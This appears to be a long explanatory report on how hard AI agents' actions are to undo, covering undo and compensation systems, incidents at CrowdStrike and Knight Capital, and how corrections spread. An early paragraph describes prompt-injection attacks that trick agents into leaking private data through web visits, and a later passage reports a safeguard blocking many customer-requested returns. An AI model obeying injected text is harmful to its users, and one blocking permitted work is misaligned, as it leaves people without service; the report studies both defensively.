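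Owners can't rely on tool makers' descriptions to learn whether a tool's effects can be undone. A maker can mark an MCP tool as read-only or destructive, but not as one whose effects can be offset. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks on 481 tools into their five classes, the results differed from the registry's labels for 118 tools. Ten tools marked read-only were in the registry's irreversible class.

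Even reading can have outside effects. An attacker may trick an agent into opening a web address that contains private data, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi examined records of 29 successful attacks on agents. Requiring approval only when a tool wrote something would have stopped the agent in 18 of them. Also treating a web visit as a possible disclosure, once the agent had read other data, would have stopped it in all 29.

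### Classifying the calls

Anthropic's figures are much more reassuring. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, and had its language model Claude read each call in context and estimate whether the action was reversible. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an e-mail to a customer.

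Of all the tools in the registry, including those that only read, 21% are irreversible. One reason for the difference is that agents use some tools more often than others. A programming agent may read and edit the same few files hundreds of times, and each of those calls was as likely to be sampled as a call that sends an e-mail. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. The two sources also used different definitions, and Claude made its judgements without the registry's three conditions for restoration.

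Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't tell whether calls were real or part of a test, and that its staff couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026 and come from one company's models. Anthropic expects agents to spread from programming into fields with higher stakes, so the share may well have risen since.

The most important weakness for judging how hard actions are to undo is that Anthropic looked at each call in isolation. A price change counts as reversible because someone can change it back, whatever the agent later does based on the new price. The 0.8% figure therefore applies only to undoing a call immediately.

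Waghmare and Sufi found a figure in between by replaying recorded runs. They applied their classes to the 8,761 calls that an agent made in 1,209 ordinary runs of simulated tasks in seven fields. Most of the calls were harmless or exactly restorable, but 1,904 (22%) fell into R2 or above and would have required approval under their rules. The agent completed 770 of the tasks successfully, and 651 of those (about 85%) included at least one call that would have required approval.

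### Few irreversible actions can do most of the harm

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, all wrong. Undoing each of the 992 reversible ones costs 1 unit, and each of the eight irreversible ones does 1,000 units of damage. The eight irreversible actions account for 89% of the total of 8,992 units. These numbers are invented, but real incidents can be just as lopsided, as when a single command deleted the database at PocketOS.

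A small share of irreversible actions can also affect a large share of long runs. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one irreversible call. In practice, such calls cluster in certain kinds of work, so many programming runs will have none, while a customer service agent may make several in an hour.

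Reversible work can also cause harm. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, cites a study in which Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports about coding agents and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of which they rated high or critical. More than 65% happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting something up, which are routine tasks in software development, the field where version control is most common.

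### Undo for cloud repairs

Cloud operations are a favourable field for undo because platforms such as Kubernetes already store declared state. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that find and repair faults in cloud systems without human help. The repairing agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands:

1. The system records the current state and blocks every other agent from making changes.
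2. The repairing agent runs its commands. Before each change, the system puts the earlier state of the affected resource on a stack.
3. The system compares the severity of the fault before and after. It keeps the changes if the severity hasn't risen.
4. If the severity has risen, or the system has crashed, an undo agent works back through the stack and has Kubernetes restore each recorded state, latest first.

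The severity is w₁A + w₂V + w₃L, where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. In another, the severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so the system keeps the result. The system refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them with safer ones. For instance, when the agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

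Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 simulated faults, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 69.2% | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Repeated attempts helped little unless the agent could start each one from a clean state. Undo also took less time and money than repeated attempts that built on earlier failures. But the percentages represent only two, three and nine faults. On a second benchmark, the system repaired nine of 18 faults. In eight of that benchmark's problems, the simulated fault disappeared once a program restarted, and the system took advantage of this. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work with real faults.

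They prove that no finished transaction leaves the fault more severe than it was at the start. The proof assumes that the undo restores the recorded state exactly, but the controllers Gu and colleagues tested often failed to do this. The undo also doesn't help a customer whose payment failed while the severity was 30.

More importantly for long runs, the system undoes a transaction only right after it ends. It has no procedure for removing a change it has already accepted while keeping later ones. Chen and colleagues are exploring whether a language model could choose to undo only some of the actions on the stack, which would be a step towards selective undo.

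### Combining snapshots with compensation

Most agents work both on their own machine and in services that other people run. Suppose an agent cleans up records in a remote database and writes a report of its changes on its own disk. Restoring a snapshot of the disk removes the report but leaves the database changed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reverses both changes.

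On the agent's machine, Planarian saves the files and the memory of running programs, storing only what has changed since the last snapshot. It also passes every request to the remote database through its own program, which copies the rows the request will change, carries out the request, and records which rows it added. These three steps take effect together or not at all. To roll back, Planarian undoes the requests one by one, starting with the latest, by deleting the added rows and putting the old values back. It then restores the local snapshot, but keeps the agent's context and adds a note on what the agent tried.

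The rollback costs R + c₁ + … + cₖ, where R is the cost of restoring the snapshot and c₁ to cₖ are the costs of compensating for the remote requests made since it was taken. The compensation costs add up, as the engineers predicted in their reply. As with any snapshot, restoring it also discards the good work done since.

In tests on system and database administration, Planarian made tasks take only 1% to 3% longer, partly because it can take snapshots while the agent waits for its language model to reply. In a Mario video game, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't, but actions in a game have no effects outside it, and no other people are working in it.

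Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent can see or change. In a real shop, every customer order breaks this assumption, and a rollback could then erase other people's later changes to the same rows. Their prototype supports only SQL commands and rejects any request it can't compensate. Each further service would need its own rules for rewriting and reversing requests.

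### Databases that branch

A branchable database goes further and lets an agent work on its own version of the data. Guo and colleagues name Neon and Dolt as examples. Such a database can create a branch without copying all the data, much as Git does for files. An owner could then merge a run's branch into the live data only after a review, as programmers do with their coding agents' separate copies of a project. Several agents could also try different approaches at once without interfering with each other. Without a branchable database, Planarian can still copy the agent's local machine for a second attempt, but it cuts that copy off from the remote service because the two attempts would interfere with each other.

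People who think owners can rebuild environments around agents would add staging by default, so that an agent's e-mails remain drafts, its orders remain in a basket and its database changes remain on a branch until something has checked them. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies this idea to agents that analyse data. The agent works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. Only validated results enter a workspace, where the system adds new versions without overwriting old ones. If a cycle fails, the system discards that cycle's changes, keeps them out of the agent's memory and tries again.

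As part of the validation, the system calculates the model's confidence in the important parts of its code with and without the evidence it has gathered. If this confidence hardly changes, the code may not be based on the evidence, and the system checks more closely. The model's confidence in a piece of text with k tokens (words or parts of words) is e raised to the power of (log p₁ + … + log pₖ)/k, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i.

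A check like this might catch the online shop's wrong prices at step 1, if the agent had read that the field holds cents. Undoing the mistake would then cost 1 unit instead of 10. If the prices passed the check, the agent would build on them as before. Sun and colleagues report that their system did 10.6% better than leading agents, including Claude Code, but this figure measures task success, not recovery. They also envisage libraries of ready-made skills with built-in checkpoints, logs and compensation, so that agents wouldn't have to manage these themselves.

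The optimists have a good case in programming and data analysis, where most of the work consists of changes to files and tables, and owners can decide where to keep them. If Anthropic's sample is representative, programming alone makes up about half of what agents do.

### Where rebuilding is harder

An owner can add branches to her own database but not to her supplier's ordering system or her bank. For those services, she can only use the cancellations or refunds they offer. *Mnemosyne* (2026) proposes a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows. It uses an exact inverse if one exists, and otherwise compensation if the time limit for it hasn't passed. If neither is available, it blocks the action or hands the case to a person. It also pairs every restored checkpoint with compensation for outside effects.

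Someone also has to know which state to save, and save it before the action. In their replay, Waghmare and Sufi simulated automatic copies for commands that add text to a file. Of 59 such commands, 15 met the conditions for a private copy, and the copies could restore all 15 files exactly. But 14 of the 15 commands came from runs under attack. In the ordinary runs, the copies reduced the number of approvals from 1,904 to 1,903. Copying other kinds of data would have helped more, although a copy can't undo an action's effect on a customer.

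Companies often fit the agent to the environment they already have. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with people who run agents, found that teams make them reliable mainly by strictly limiting where they work and what they may do alone. In five of the cases, connecting an agent to older systems with security and compliance rules reduced what it could do or where the company could use it. Environments where actions are easy to undo may therefore account for a large share of what agents do today partly because companies keep agents out of other environments.

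A restorable environment doesn't help much if the agent's plan is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error lay in a plan or policy that would have led to the same mistake again. Errors typically entered about 18% of the way through a run and typically stayed hidden for 67% of its length. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. A language model made these judgements and mostly rated its own confidence as medium. The tasks were mainly research questions, so the proportions may not carry over to agents that manage shops or servers. They still suggest that many failed runs need a correction to the plan as well as a rollback.

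### Refusing what has no way back

If an environment offers no undo for some actions, an owner can forbid the agent to take them. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. The program uses a list, written by hand for each field of work, of which tools reverse or compensate for which others. From this list it assembles a sequence of recovery steps and scores each step between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete sequence.

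Taking the minimum has the advantage that one irreversible step is enough to block an action, but it ignores how the effort of several steps adds up. A recovery that needs ten cancellations, each scored 0.81, gets the same score as one that needs only one. The program also never carries out the recovery steps, so it doesn't test whether they would work.

Kang and colleagues tried the safeguard with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. The average task score was higher than with no safeguard in eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. For the retailer, five of the six models did worse, including gpt-oss-120B, whose score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

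Even the airline gains may not have come from the search for a way back. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed almost all the recovery relations from the list, so that the program blocked nearly every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list. The weaker models may have made fewer mistakes simply because they did less. The scores also measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm the program prevented. Kang and colleagues didn't measure how much work it took to write the lists, and anyone using the program in a new field would have to write new ones.

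The blocked actions help explain the losses at the retailer. With gpt-oss-120B, the program stopped 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them, because both have effects outside the retailer's system. Many of these attempts may have been what the customer had asked for.

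## What happens when an effect leaves the system?

An owner can avoid much of the damage that a rollback can't repair by forbidding her agent to take any action with outside effects, but then it can't accept returns, pay suppliers or answer customers. If she wants that work done, she needs a way to handle effects she can't undo. Database designers already faced this problem when Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted a computer system's actions by whether a program can undo them.

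### Real actions

A transaction is a group of actions that a database performs completely or not at all. If the transaction commits, its results become permanent. If it aborts, the database removes its effects. Gray divides the actions in a transaction into three classes:

- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need undoing.
- Protected actions, such as changing a customer's record, are ones that the database can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts.
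- Real actions are ones that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

He compares a database's log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth. Following the string back to the entrance reversed Theseus's journey in but didn't bring the Minotaur back to life.

Gray's rule is to put off real actions until the transaction commits. Until then, the database only lists them. If the transaction aborts, they never happen. If it commits, the database performs the listed actions, and it numbers the entries so that it can skip duplicates after a crash.

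In the online shop, this rule would keep the quotes from step 9 on the list until all ten steps had succeeded. That would help if the checkout test at step 5 had failed. But every step succeeded with the wrong prices, so the database would commit and send the quotes.

### The output commit problem

Programmers who build crash-recovery systems call a related difficulty the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the outside world as a participant that never fails, keeps no state for the others and cannot roll back. For example, a printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed.

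Suppose the shop's agent saves a checkpoint at 9:40, e-mails a quote at 9:45 and crashes at 9:50. After the restore it has no record of the quote, but the customer does. The agent may then send a second quote with a different price. To prevent this, the software has to make sure before it releases a message that it will never need to return to a state from before that message:

1. The agent produces the message, and the software holds it.
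2. The software saves whatever it would need to recreate the agent's present state. This can be a new checkpoint, or a log of everything unpredictable since the last one, including the language model's outputs.
3. Once that information is in safe storage, the software releases the message.

The software also saves each incoming message before the agent processes it.

Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead of these precautions by how long an output waits and how much the whole system slows down. Coordinated checkpoints prevent the domino effect but make outputs wait a long time, because all the programs have to save a matching set of states before any of them can send something outside. Logging avoids that round of checkpoints, but in its most cautious form a program has to wait for each unpredictable event to reach storage before anyone else can see the event's effects, so it runs more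 slowly even when nothing fails.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, many agent frameworks don't log which effects they have released, so a restored agent can't look up what has already reached the outside world.

Like message logs, these precautions help only with crashes. Software that solved the output commit problem perfectly would preserve the mistaken 40-cent quote as reliably as a correct one. No software can guarantee, before a message is sent, that nobody will ever find a mistake that gives them a reason to return to the state before it.

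### What remains after the best response

Outside effects differ in how much an owner can still do about them.

| Effect | Best available response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, such as sending customers' addresses to the wrong company | Ask the recipient to delete them | What the recipient has read, and any copies |
| Payment | Refund it, or ask for the money back | Fees and lost time, or the whole sum if the recipient refuses |
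| Message, such as a wrong quote | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient did before reading it |
| Order or trade | Cancel it, return the goods or make the opposite trade | Fees, price changes and goods already made to order |
| Physical act, such as cutting cloth to the wrong size | Repair or replace the object | Wasted material and time, and any injury |

The rows are not ranked by how hard the effects are to undo, because that depends more on the details of an effect than on its type. If an agent discloses a password, the owner can make it useless within minutes by changing it, but she can't do this with a medical record. A payment is usually easy to recover from a regular supplier but may be gone for good if it went to a fraudster.

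In every row, the owner depends on someone else or on materials she can't restore. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for agents' changes to files and databases, acknowledged the same limitation in his own product, telling IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

### The cost of one sent message

Suppose restoring the shop's own data costs 5 dollars, however many steps the agent has taken. At step 9, the agent quotes 20 customers 40 cents a lamp. Correcting the quote costs 2 dollars per customer. The shop paid 20 dollars for each lamp, so if a customer orders 50 and the owner honours the quote, she loses 50 × 19.60 = 980 dollars.

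Let R be the cost of the restore, N the number of recipients, a the cost of a correction, m the number of customers who order before it arrives, and h the loss on each order. The total is R + Na + mh. If one customer an hour orders fifty lamps, it develops like this:

| When the owner notices | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Quotes still in the outgoing queue | $5 |
| Just after sending | $45 |
| One hour later | $1,025 |
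| Eight hours later | $7,885 |

The restore costs 5 dollars in every row. Better engineering could make it free, but that would save the owner almost nothing, because after the first hour nearly all of the cost comes from m, which depends on how fast customers read their e-mail.

The agent does nothing during those eight hours, so the set of dependent steps, D(S), doesn't grow. Yet the later undo cost is much higher than the immediate one. The formula from the shop example, |S| + |D(S)|, can't reflect this increase because it counts only the agent's own steps.

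### Holding effects back

The most effective remedy is to keep an effect inside the system until someone has had a chance to find any mistake. Owners can do this in several ways, but all of them slow the work.

- With staging, drafts and orders wait until a person releases them, which may take minutes during office hours and days over a holiday.
- With an outbox, the program stores each outgoing message in its own database, in the same transaction as the change that led to it. A separate program sends the messages afterwards. The wait can be very short, but this stops only the messages of transactions that abort.
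- A fixed delay gives people time to cancel, as with the four hours for which Brown and Patterson's mail server held back its bounce messages. Correct messages arrive late too.
- With batch approval, a person reviews many drafts in one sitting. This interrupts the reviewer less often, but if drafts arrive evenly and she reviews them once a day, the average draft waits twelve hours.

IT Brew describes two small examples from CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus. For a company whose agent arranges sales meetings, he added a step that asks the user to confirm each proposed meeting. The company had wanted speed, but accepted the check once it saw how much depended on accurate data. For a cleaning company, he set up a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store, so an employee can reverse a change that would overwrite a good record. Combs gives no figures for the delay or the mistakes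 prevented.

How much a delay slows an agent depends on whether it needs replies to continue. Suppose it must send 12 messages and the owner holds each for an hour. If the agent can write all 12 at once, the hours overlap and the work finishes one hour later. If it needs the answer to each message before it can write the next, the delays add up to 12 hours, on top of the time the recipients take to answer. Batch approval doesn't help in that case, because there is never more than one draft to approve.

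Many tasks are of this second kind. The purchasing agent that Prakash describes can't compare suppliers' prices until it has asked for them. The agent in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that messaged the wrong person needed a colleague to tell it where to find a set of files. It spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. A reviewer might have noticed the wrong recipient, but a half-hour delay would have outlasted the run, which took only 22 minutes.

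An agent can sometimes avoid the wait by continuing as though the held action had gone through. It might draft an order for 100 lamps, then plan the storeroom and the next month's advertising around them. If the owner rejects the order the next day, those plans need correcting too. These repairs take place inside the system, which is an improvement, but they are still superadditive. Waiting can also make a correct action wrong, for instance if the supplier raises its price in the meantime.

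A delay helps only if it lasts longer than the mistake stays hidden. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, errors typically stayed hidden for 67% of the run. At that rate, the owner of a 48-hour run would have to hold effects back for about 32 hours. This estimate is rough because most of the failed runs were short attempts at research questions, but it suggests that the longest runs need delays few businesses would accept.

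Long delays cause trouble even inside a database. To keep others from relying on unfinished work, a database locks the records that a transaction has changed, so other transactions have to wait. If two transactions each wait for the other, neither can continue until the database aborts one of them. Gray reports that the frequency of such deadlocks appears to rise with the square of the number of simultaneous transactions and the fourth power of their size. Doubling the size of each transaction would therefore produce 16 times as many deadlocks. In 1981 the largest airlines and banks had about 100 transactions active at any instant, and each lasted a second or two. Gray doubted that the method would work for transactions that took days or weeks, as some agents' tasks do today.

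He proposed letting long transactions release their locks while they are idle. Other transactions can then see and use the unfinished work, so the database can no longer simply erase it if the long transaction fails. The database can still undo the work if the undo commutes with what other transactions have done since, as it does when every transaction only adds and subtracts. Otherwise, undoing it requires compensation.

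### Compensation and what it leaves behind

Accountants compensated for errors with reversing entries long before computers existed. Gray notes that if a company underpays somebody, the remedy is another transaction that pays the missing amount.

His main example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and hotel rooms for one customer. The customer sees a single transaction, but each booking is a completed transaction with a separate company. If the customer cancels, the agent can't erase the bookings and has to ask each company to cancel its own. Gray proposes that the software record the matching cancellation with every booking:

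1. When a booking succeeds, it returns the name of the operation that would cancel it, along with the details that operation needs.
2. The software stores these in a log that the user can read.
3. If the customer cancels the trip, the software runs the stored cancellations.
4. If an automatic cancellation isn't possible, the last resort is to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

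Gray thought this would take little extra programming, because most applications already had a compensating transaction. He had in mind businesses such as airlines and car rental firms, which expect cancellations and have a procedure for them. Agents' tools seem less likely to have a compensating action, since by Waghmare and Sufi's rough labels, only about 9% of those that change something are compensable.

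If each booking has its own fixed cancellation fee, the fees add up, as the engineers predict in their reply. But fees often rise as the journey approaches, and after departure an empty seat has no value to anyone. The total is still the sum of the costs of cancelling each booking, but each of those costs grows with time.

Compensation also leaves effects that don't appear in the travel agent's accounts. While the hotel was holding the room, it may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking doesn't bring that guest back. Gray acknowledges that his method gives up the all-or-nothing property because other people can see and respond to something that the travel agent later cancels.

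Gray also mentions a more ambitious design, by Davies and Bjork, that recorded which transactions had used which values. After a correction, the system could pass the new value to every transaction that had relied on the wrong one. Most people were put off because they expected it to perform poorly, and Graham Wood showed that the dependency records would grow exponentially. Retro later made a related idea practical on a single computer.

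A compensating action is itself an outside effect, so it can go wrong like any other. If the correction sent to the 20 customers contains another wrong price, the owner has 20 more messages to correct.

### A quick withdrawal at CrowdStrike

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file after 78 minutes, and its customers spent days recovering. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches companies' computers for signs of attack. The company sends it new detection settings several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024).

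One part of Falcon supplied 20 values for comparison, but the definition of the settings listed 21. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read that value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a file released on 19 July was the first to require a particular value there. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

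CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Machines that connected after that were safe. Reverting the file couldn't repair machines that had already received it. Falcon loads early while Windows starts, so many of them crashed again on every restart. SecurityWeek reported that some couldn't stay online long enough to receive the good version.

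CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* advised customers to restart each machine and let it try to download the corrected file, preferably over a cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, somebody had to start it in a repair mode and open CrowdStrike's folder by hand. The company introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. More than 97% of the Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

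CrowdStrike's part of the undo was to issue a single replacement file. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. If just one in ten had needed ten minutes of manual work, the total would have been about 142,000 hours.

Most of these machines could be restored, but only by their owners. A laptop in a hospital was inside the hospital's boundary but outside CrowdStrike's, so whether an effect counts as external depends on who has to undo it. Repairing the machines also didn't recover the service that hospitals and airlines had lost during the outage.

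Undoing the update took a lot of work because the file reached millions of recipients before anyone withdrew it. None of CrowdStrike's later work depended on the file, unlike in the shop example with its nine dependent steps. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, first to a small group and then to wider ones, and collects measurements between stages. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

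CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages. It did not do this with the settings files because they respond to new methods of attack, and a customer who waits for one goes without that protection. A short wait between stages would probably have been enough to reveal this fault, since a machine crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of event that the file covered.

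### A rollback that made things worse at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over 460 million dollars in August 2012 on trades that its software made in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting on 1 August. The code went into the router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. It was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth.

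When the market opened, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed purchases and sales, and it never tested Power Peg again, so the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

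Knight's staff then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders with the marker kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem".

The old code had been harmless for years because no incoming order carried the marker. By the morning of 1 August, customers were taking part in the new programme and their orders carried it. Knight could restore its servers' earlier software, but that software was safe only if orders lacked the marker, and Knight could not restore the earlier stream of orders.

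Knight could have fixed the fault much more cheaply before the market opened at 9:30, by copying the missing code to one server. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

Knight also lacked an automatic way to hold orders back. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. It ended up buying about 3.5 billion dollars' worth of some stocks and selling about 3.15 billion dollars' worth of others that it didn't own and still had to deliver. Knight couldn't cancel these trades, so it had to compensate for them by trading at whatever prices the market offered, and it lost about 7% of the two sums combined.

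The loss measures only the harm to Knight. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes. The faulty orders gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. Closing Knight's positions did not compensate anyone who had bought at an inflated price. To compensate that person exactly, Knight would have had to know what the price would have been without those orders.

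## What if people and other systems have already acted on the output?

The traders who bought at inflated prices had no connection to Knight Capital's computers, but they acted on the prices they saw. People and programs inside a company can likewise act on an AI agent's output, even if the agent never sends a message or makes a payment.

Suppose the shop's agent saves its sales forecast from step 7 in a shared folder. Because the agent has the lamps priced at 40 cents, it predicts 600 orders a week, when 100 would be realistic. The warehouse manager reads the forecast on Monday and hires four packers on Tuesday. On Friday the owner discovers the wrong prices, corrects the table and has the agent redo the forecast. The file now contains the right figure, but the shop still employs four packers it doesn't need.

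The hiring depends on the forecast through semantic coupling, which arises when a person or system acts on the content of an output and no technical link records it. An action depends on an output in this way if different content would have led to a different action. When a product page looks up its prices in a table, the dependency is recorded, because a program can find every page that does so. A log could show at most that the manager opened a file. She might have ignored it, or heard the figure in a meeting without opening anything.

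The mechanisms from the earlier sections all miss this link:

- An idempotent forecast is safe to calculate again, but a repeat doesn't affect what the manager did after the first one.
- If the shop declares its staff list, the manager has added four packers to the declaration, so a controller would keep them in place.
- In a replay, her payroll entries have no recorded input that changed. A system like Retro would therefore keep them, and Brown and Patterson's squash procedure covers only later actions that pass through the same logged system.
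- Restoring a snapshot of the payroll database would delete the packers' records but not their contracts.

The formula |S| + |D(S)| leaves out the cost of correcting what people and other systems did in response to the output, as it did for the mistaken quotes. If A(t) people and systems have acted on the output by time t, and correcting what each one did costs w on average, the owner has to add wA(t) to the later undo cost. She can usually calculate |S| and |D(S)| from a log, but she often knows neither w nor A(t).

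### Copies, memories and undeclared consumers

The forecast can have effects through other channels besides a manager's decision:

- An employee copies "600 orders a week" into a loan application. Correcting the forecast doesn't change the application. Until someone does correct the forecast, anyone who compares the two documents will find that they agree and may take this as confirmation.
- A purchasing agent reads the forecast and saves the figure in its memory, perhaps as part of a summary that no longer names the source.
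- A company trains a language model on its internal documents, including the forecast. Deleting the document afterwards doesn't change the model's parameters.
- A script reads the forecast every night and orders cardboard boxes to match.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls a program like this script an undeclared consumer. The paper describes machine-learning systems at Google, where one program often writes its predictions to files or logs that others can read. Engineers under deadline pressure use whatever data is most convenient, and the owner of the predictions may never find out. Even an improvement to the first program can then disrupt the programs that use its predictions, as Hyrum's law would predict.

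A correction can do harm if the people or systems using the output have adapted to the error. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned from a badly calibrated input. If someone corrects the input without telling the model's owners, the model's results suddenly change. Similarly, a manager who has noticed that the agent's forecasts usually run a fifth too high may subtract a fifth by habit, and she will order too little once the forecasts are right.

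Two systems can also affect each other without sharing any data. The paper's example is two investment companies whose programs both predict share prices. A fault in one program changes what its company buys, which moves share prices, and the other program reacts. Access logs wouldn't show this connection, because neither program reads the other's output. The paper draws on the engineers' experience and doesn't measure how often any of this happens or what it costs.

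### How far one output can spread

In the example of the mistaken quotes, the owner knew that the agent had written to 20 customers. With an internal forecast, she may not know how many people have the figure.

Suppose the agent gives a forecast to three people on the first day, and everyone who receives it passes it on once, the next day, to three people who haven't seen it. After t days, the forecast has reached 3 + 9 + … + 3ᵗ people, or (3ᵗ⁺¹ − 3)/2. If it instead gets three new readers a day and nobody passes it on, it has reached only 3t people.

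| Days | Everyone passes it on to three others | Three new readers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 39 | 9 |
| 4 | 120 | 12 |

Real spread levels off. In a company of 500 people, the figures in the middle column could continue only until the fifth day, when 363 people would have seen the forecast. The sixth day would require 1,092. Most documents probably never spread like this, because few readers pass them on. If the first three readers each told an average of half a person, and later readers did the same, the total would never exceed six.

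Only some readers of a forecast also act on it. If one in twenty makes a decision because of it, 120 readers make six decisions. As with the quotes, this part of the undo cost grows with time and the number of people reached, even though the agent acted only once.

A correction has to spread through the same people, who may be less inclined to pass it on. Suppose the owner finds the mistake after four days, the forecast stops spreading, and she tells the three original readers. If each person who hears the correction has an even chance of passing it on to the three people they told, it reaches an average of about 24 of the 120 people (3 + 4.5 + 6.75 + 10.1).

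### Guesses and apologies

Pat Helland, who designed databases and distributed systems at Microsoft and Amazon, has argued that businesses should accept such mistakes and plan for them. In *Building on Quicksand* (2009), he and David Campbell describe computing as memories, guesses and apologies. The memories are a program's records of what it has seen so far. The program acts on them without waiting for information from other programs, so its action is a guess. If the guess was wrong, the business apologises.

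Two warehouses with separate stock lists may each promise a customer the last lamp. They could prevent this by checking with each other before every sale, but then neither could sell anything while the connection was down. Helland and Campbell point out that a business needs a way to apologise even if the warehouses check, since a forklift can crush the last lamp after it is sold. They suggest sending such problems to a person first, and writing software to handle the common ones if that becomes too expensive.

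This is a strong argument for loose coupling. The components can work independently because the business has agreed to deal with inconsistencies later. The cost stays additive if each apology has a limited price, such as a voucher, and doesn't require further apologies. But the business also has to know whom to apologise to, and loose coupling doesn't solve that problem. A customer with an order number is easy to find, but a colleague who copied a forecast into a loan application isn't on any list, and the bank that read the application doesn't know that the figure came from an agent.

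### Beliefs after a correction

Readers may continue to rely on the original information even after they receive a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment. People read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, for example carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. The readers then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

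The standard design has two comparison groups, one that never receives the correction and one that never reads the false cause. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically makes people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. This can happen even when they remember the correction.

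Researchers disagree about how much misinformation continues to influence people after it is corrected. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a very small average remaining influence, with a barely statistically significant correlation of −0.05. But Chan and Albarracín (2023) concluded from a meta-analysis of false claims about science that attempts to debunk them were, on average, unsuccessful.

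Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this conclusion came from averaging two different measurements. The average counted how far a correction moved people's beliefs as positive and how much of the false belief remained as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose 10 pounds and lost 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 pounds not lost gives zero, as if the diet had done nothing.

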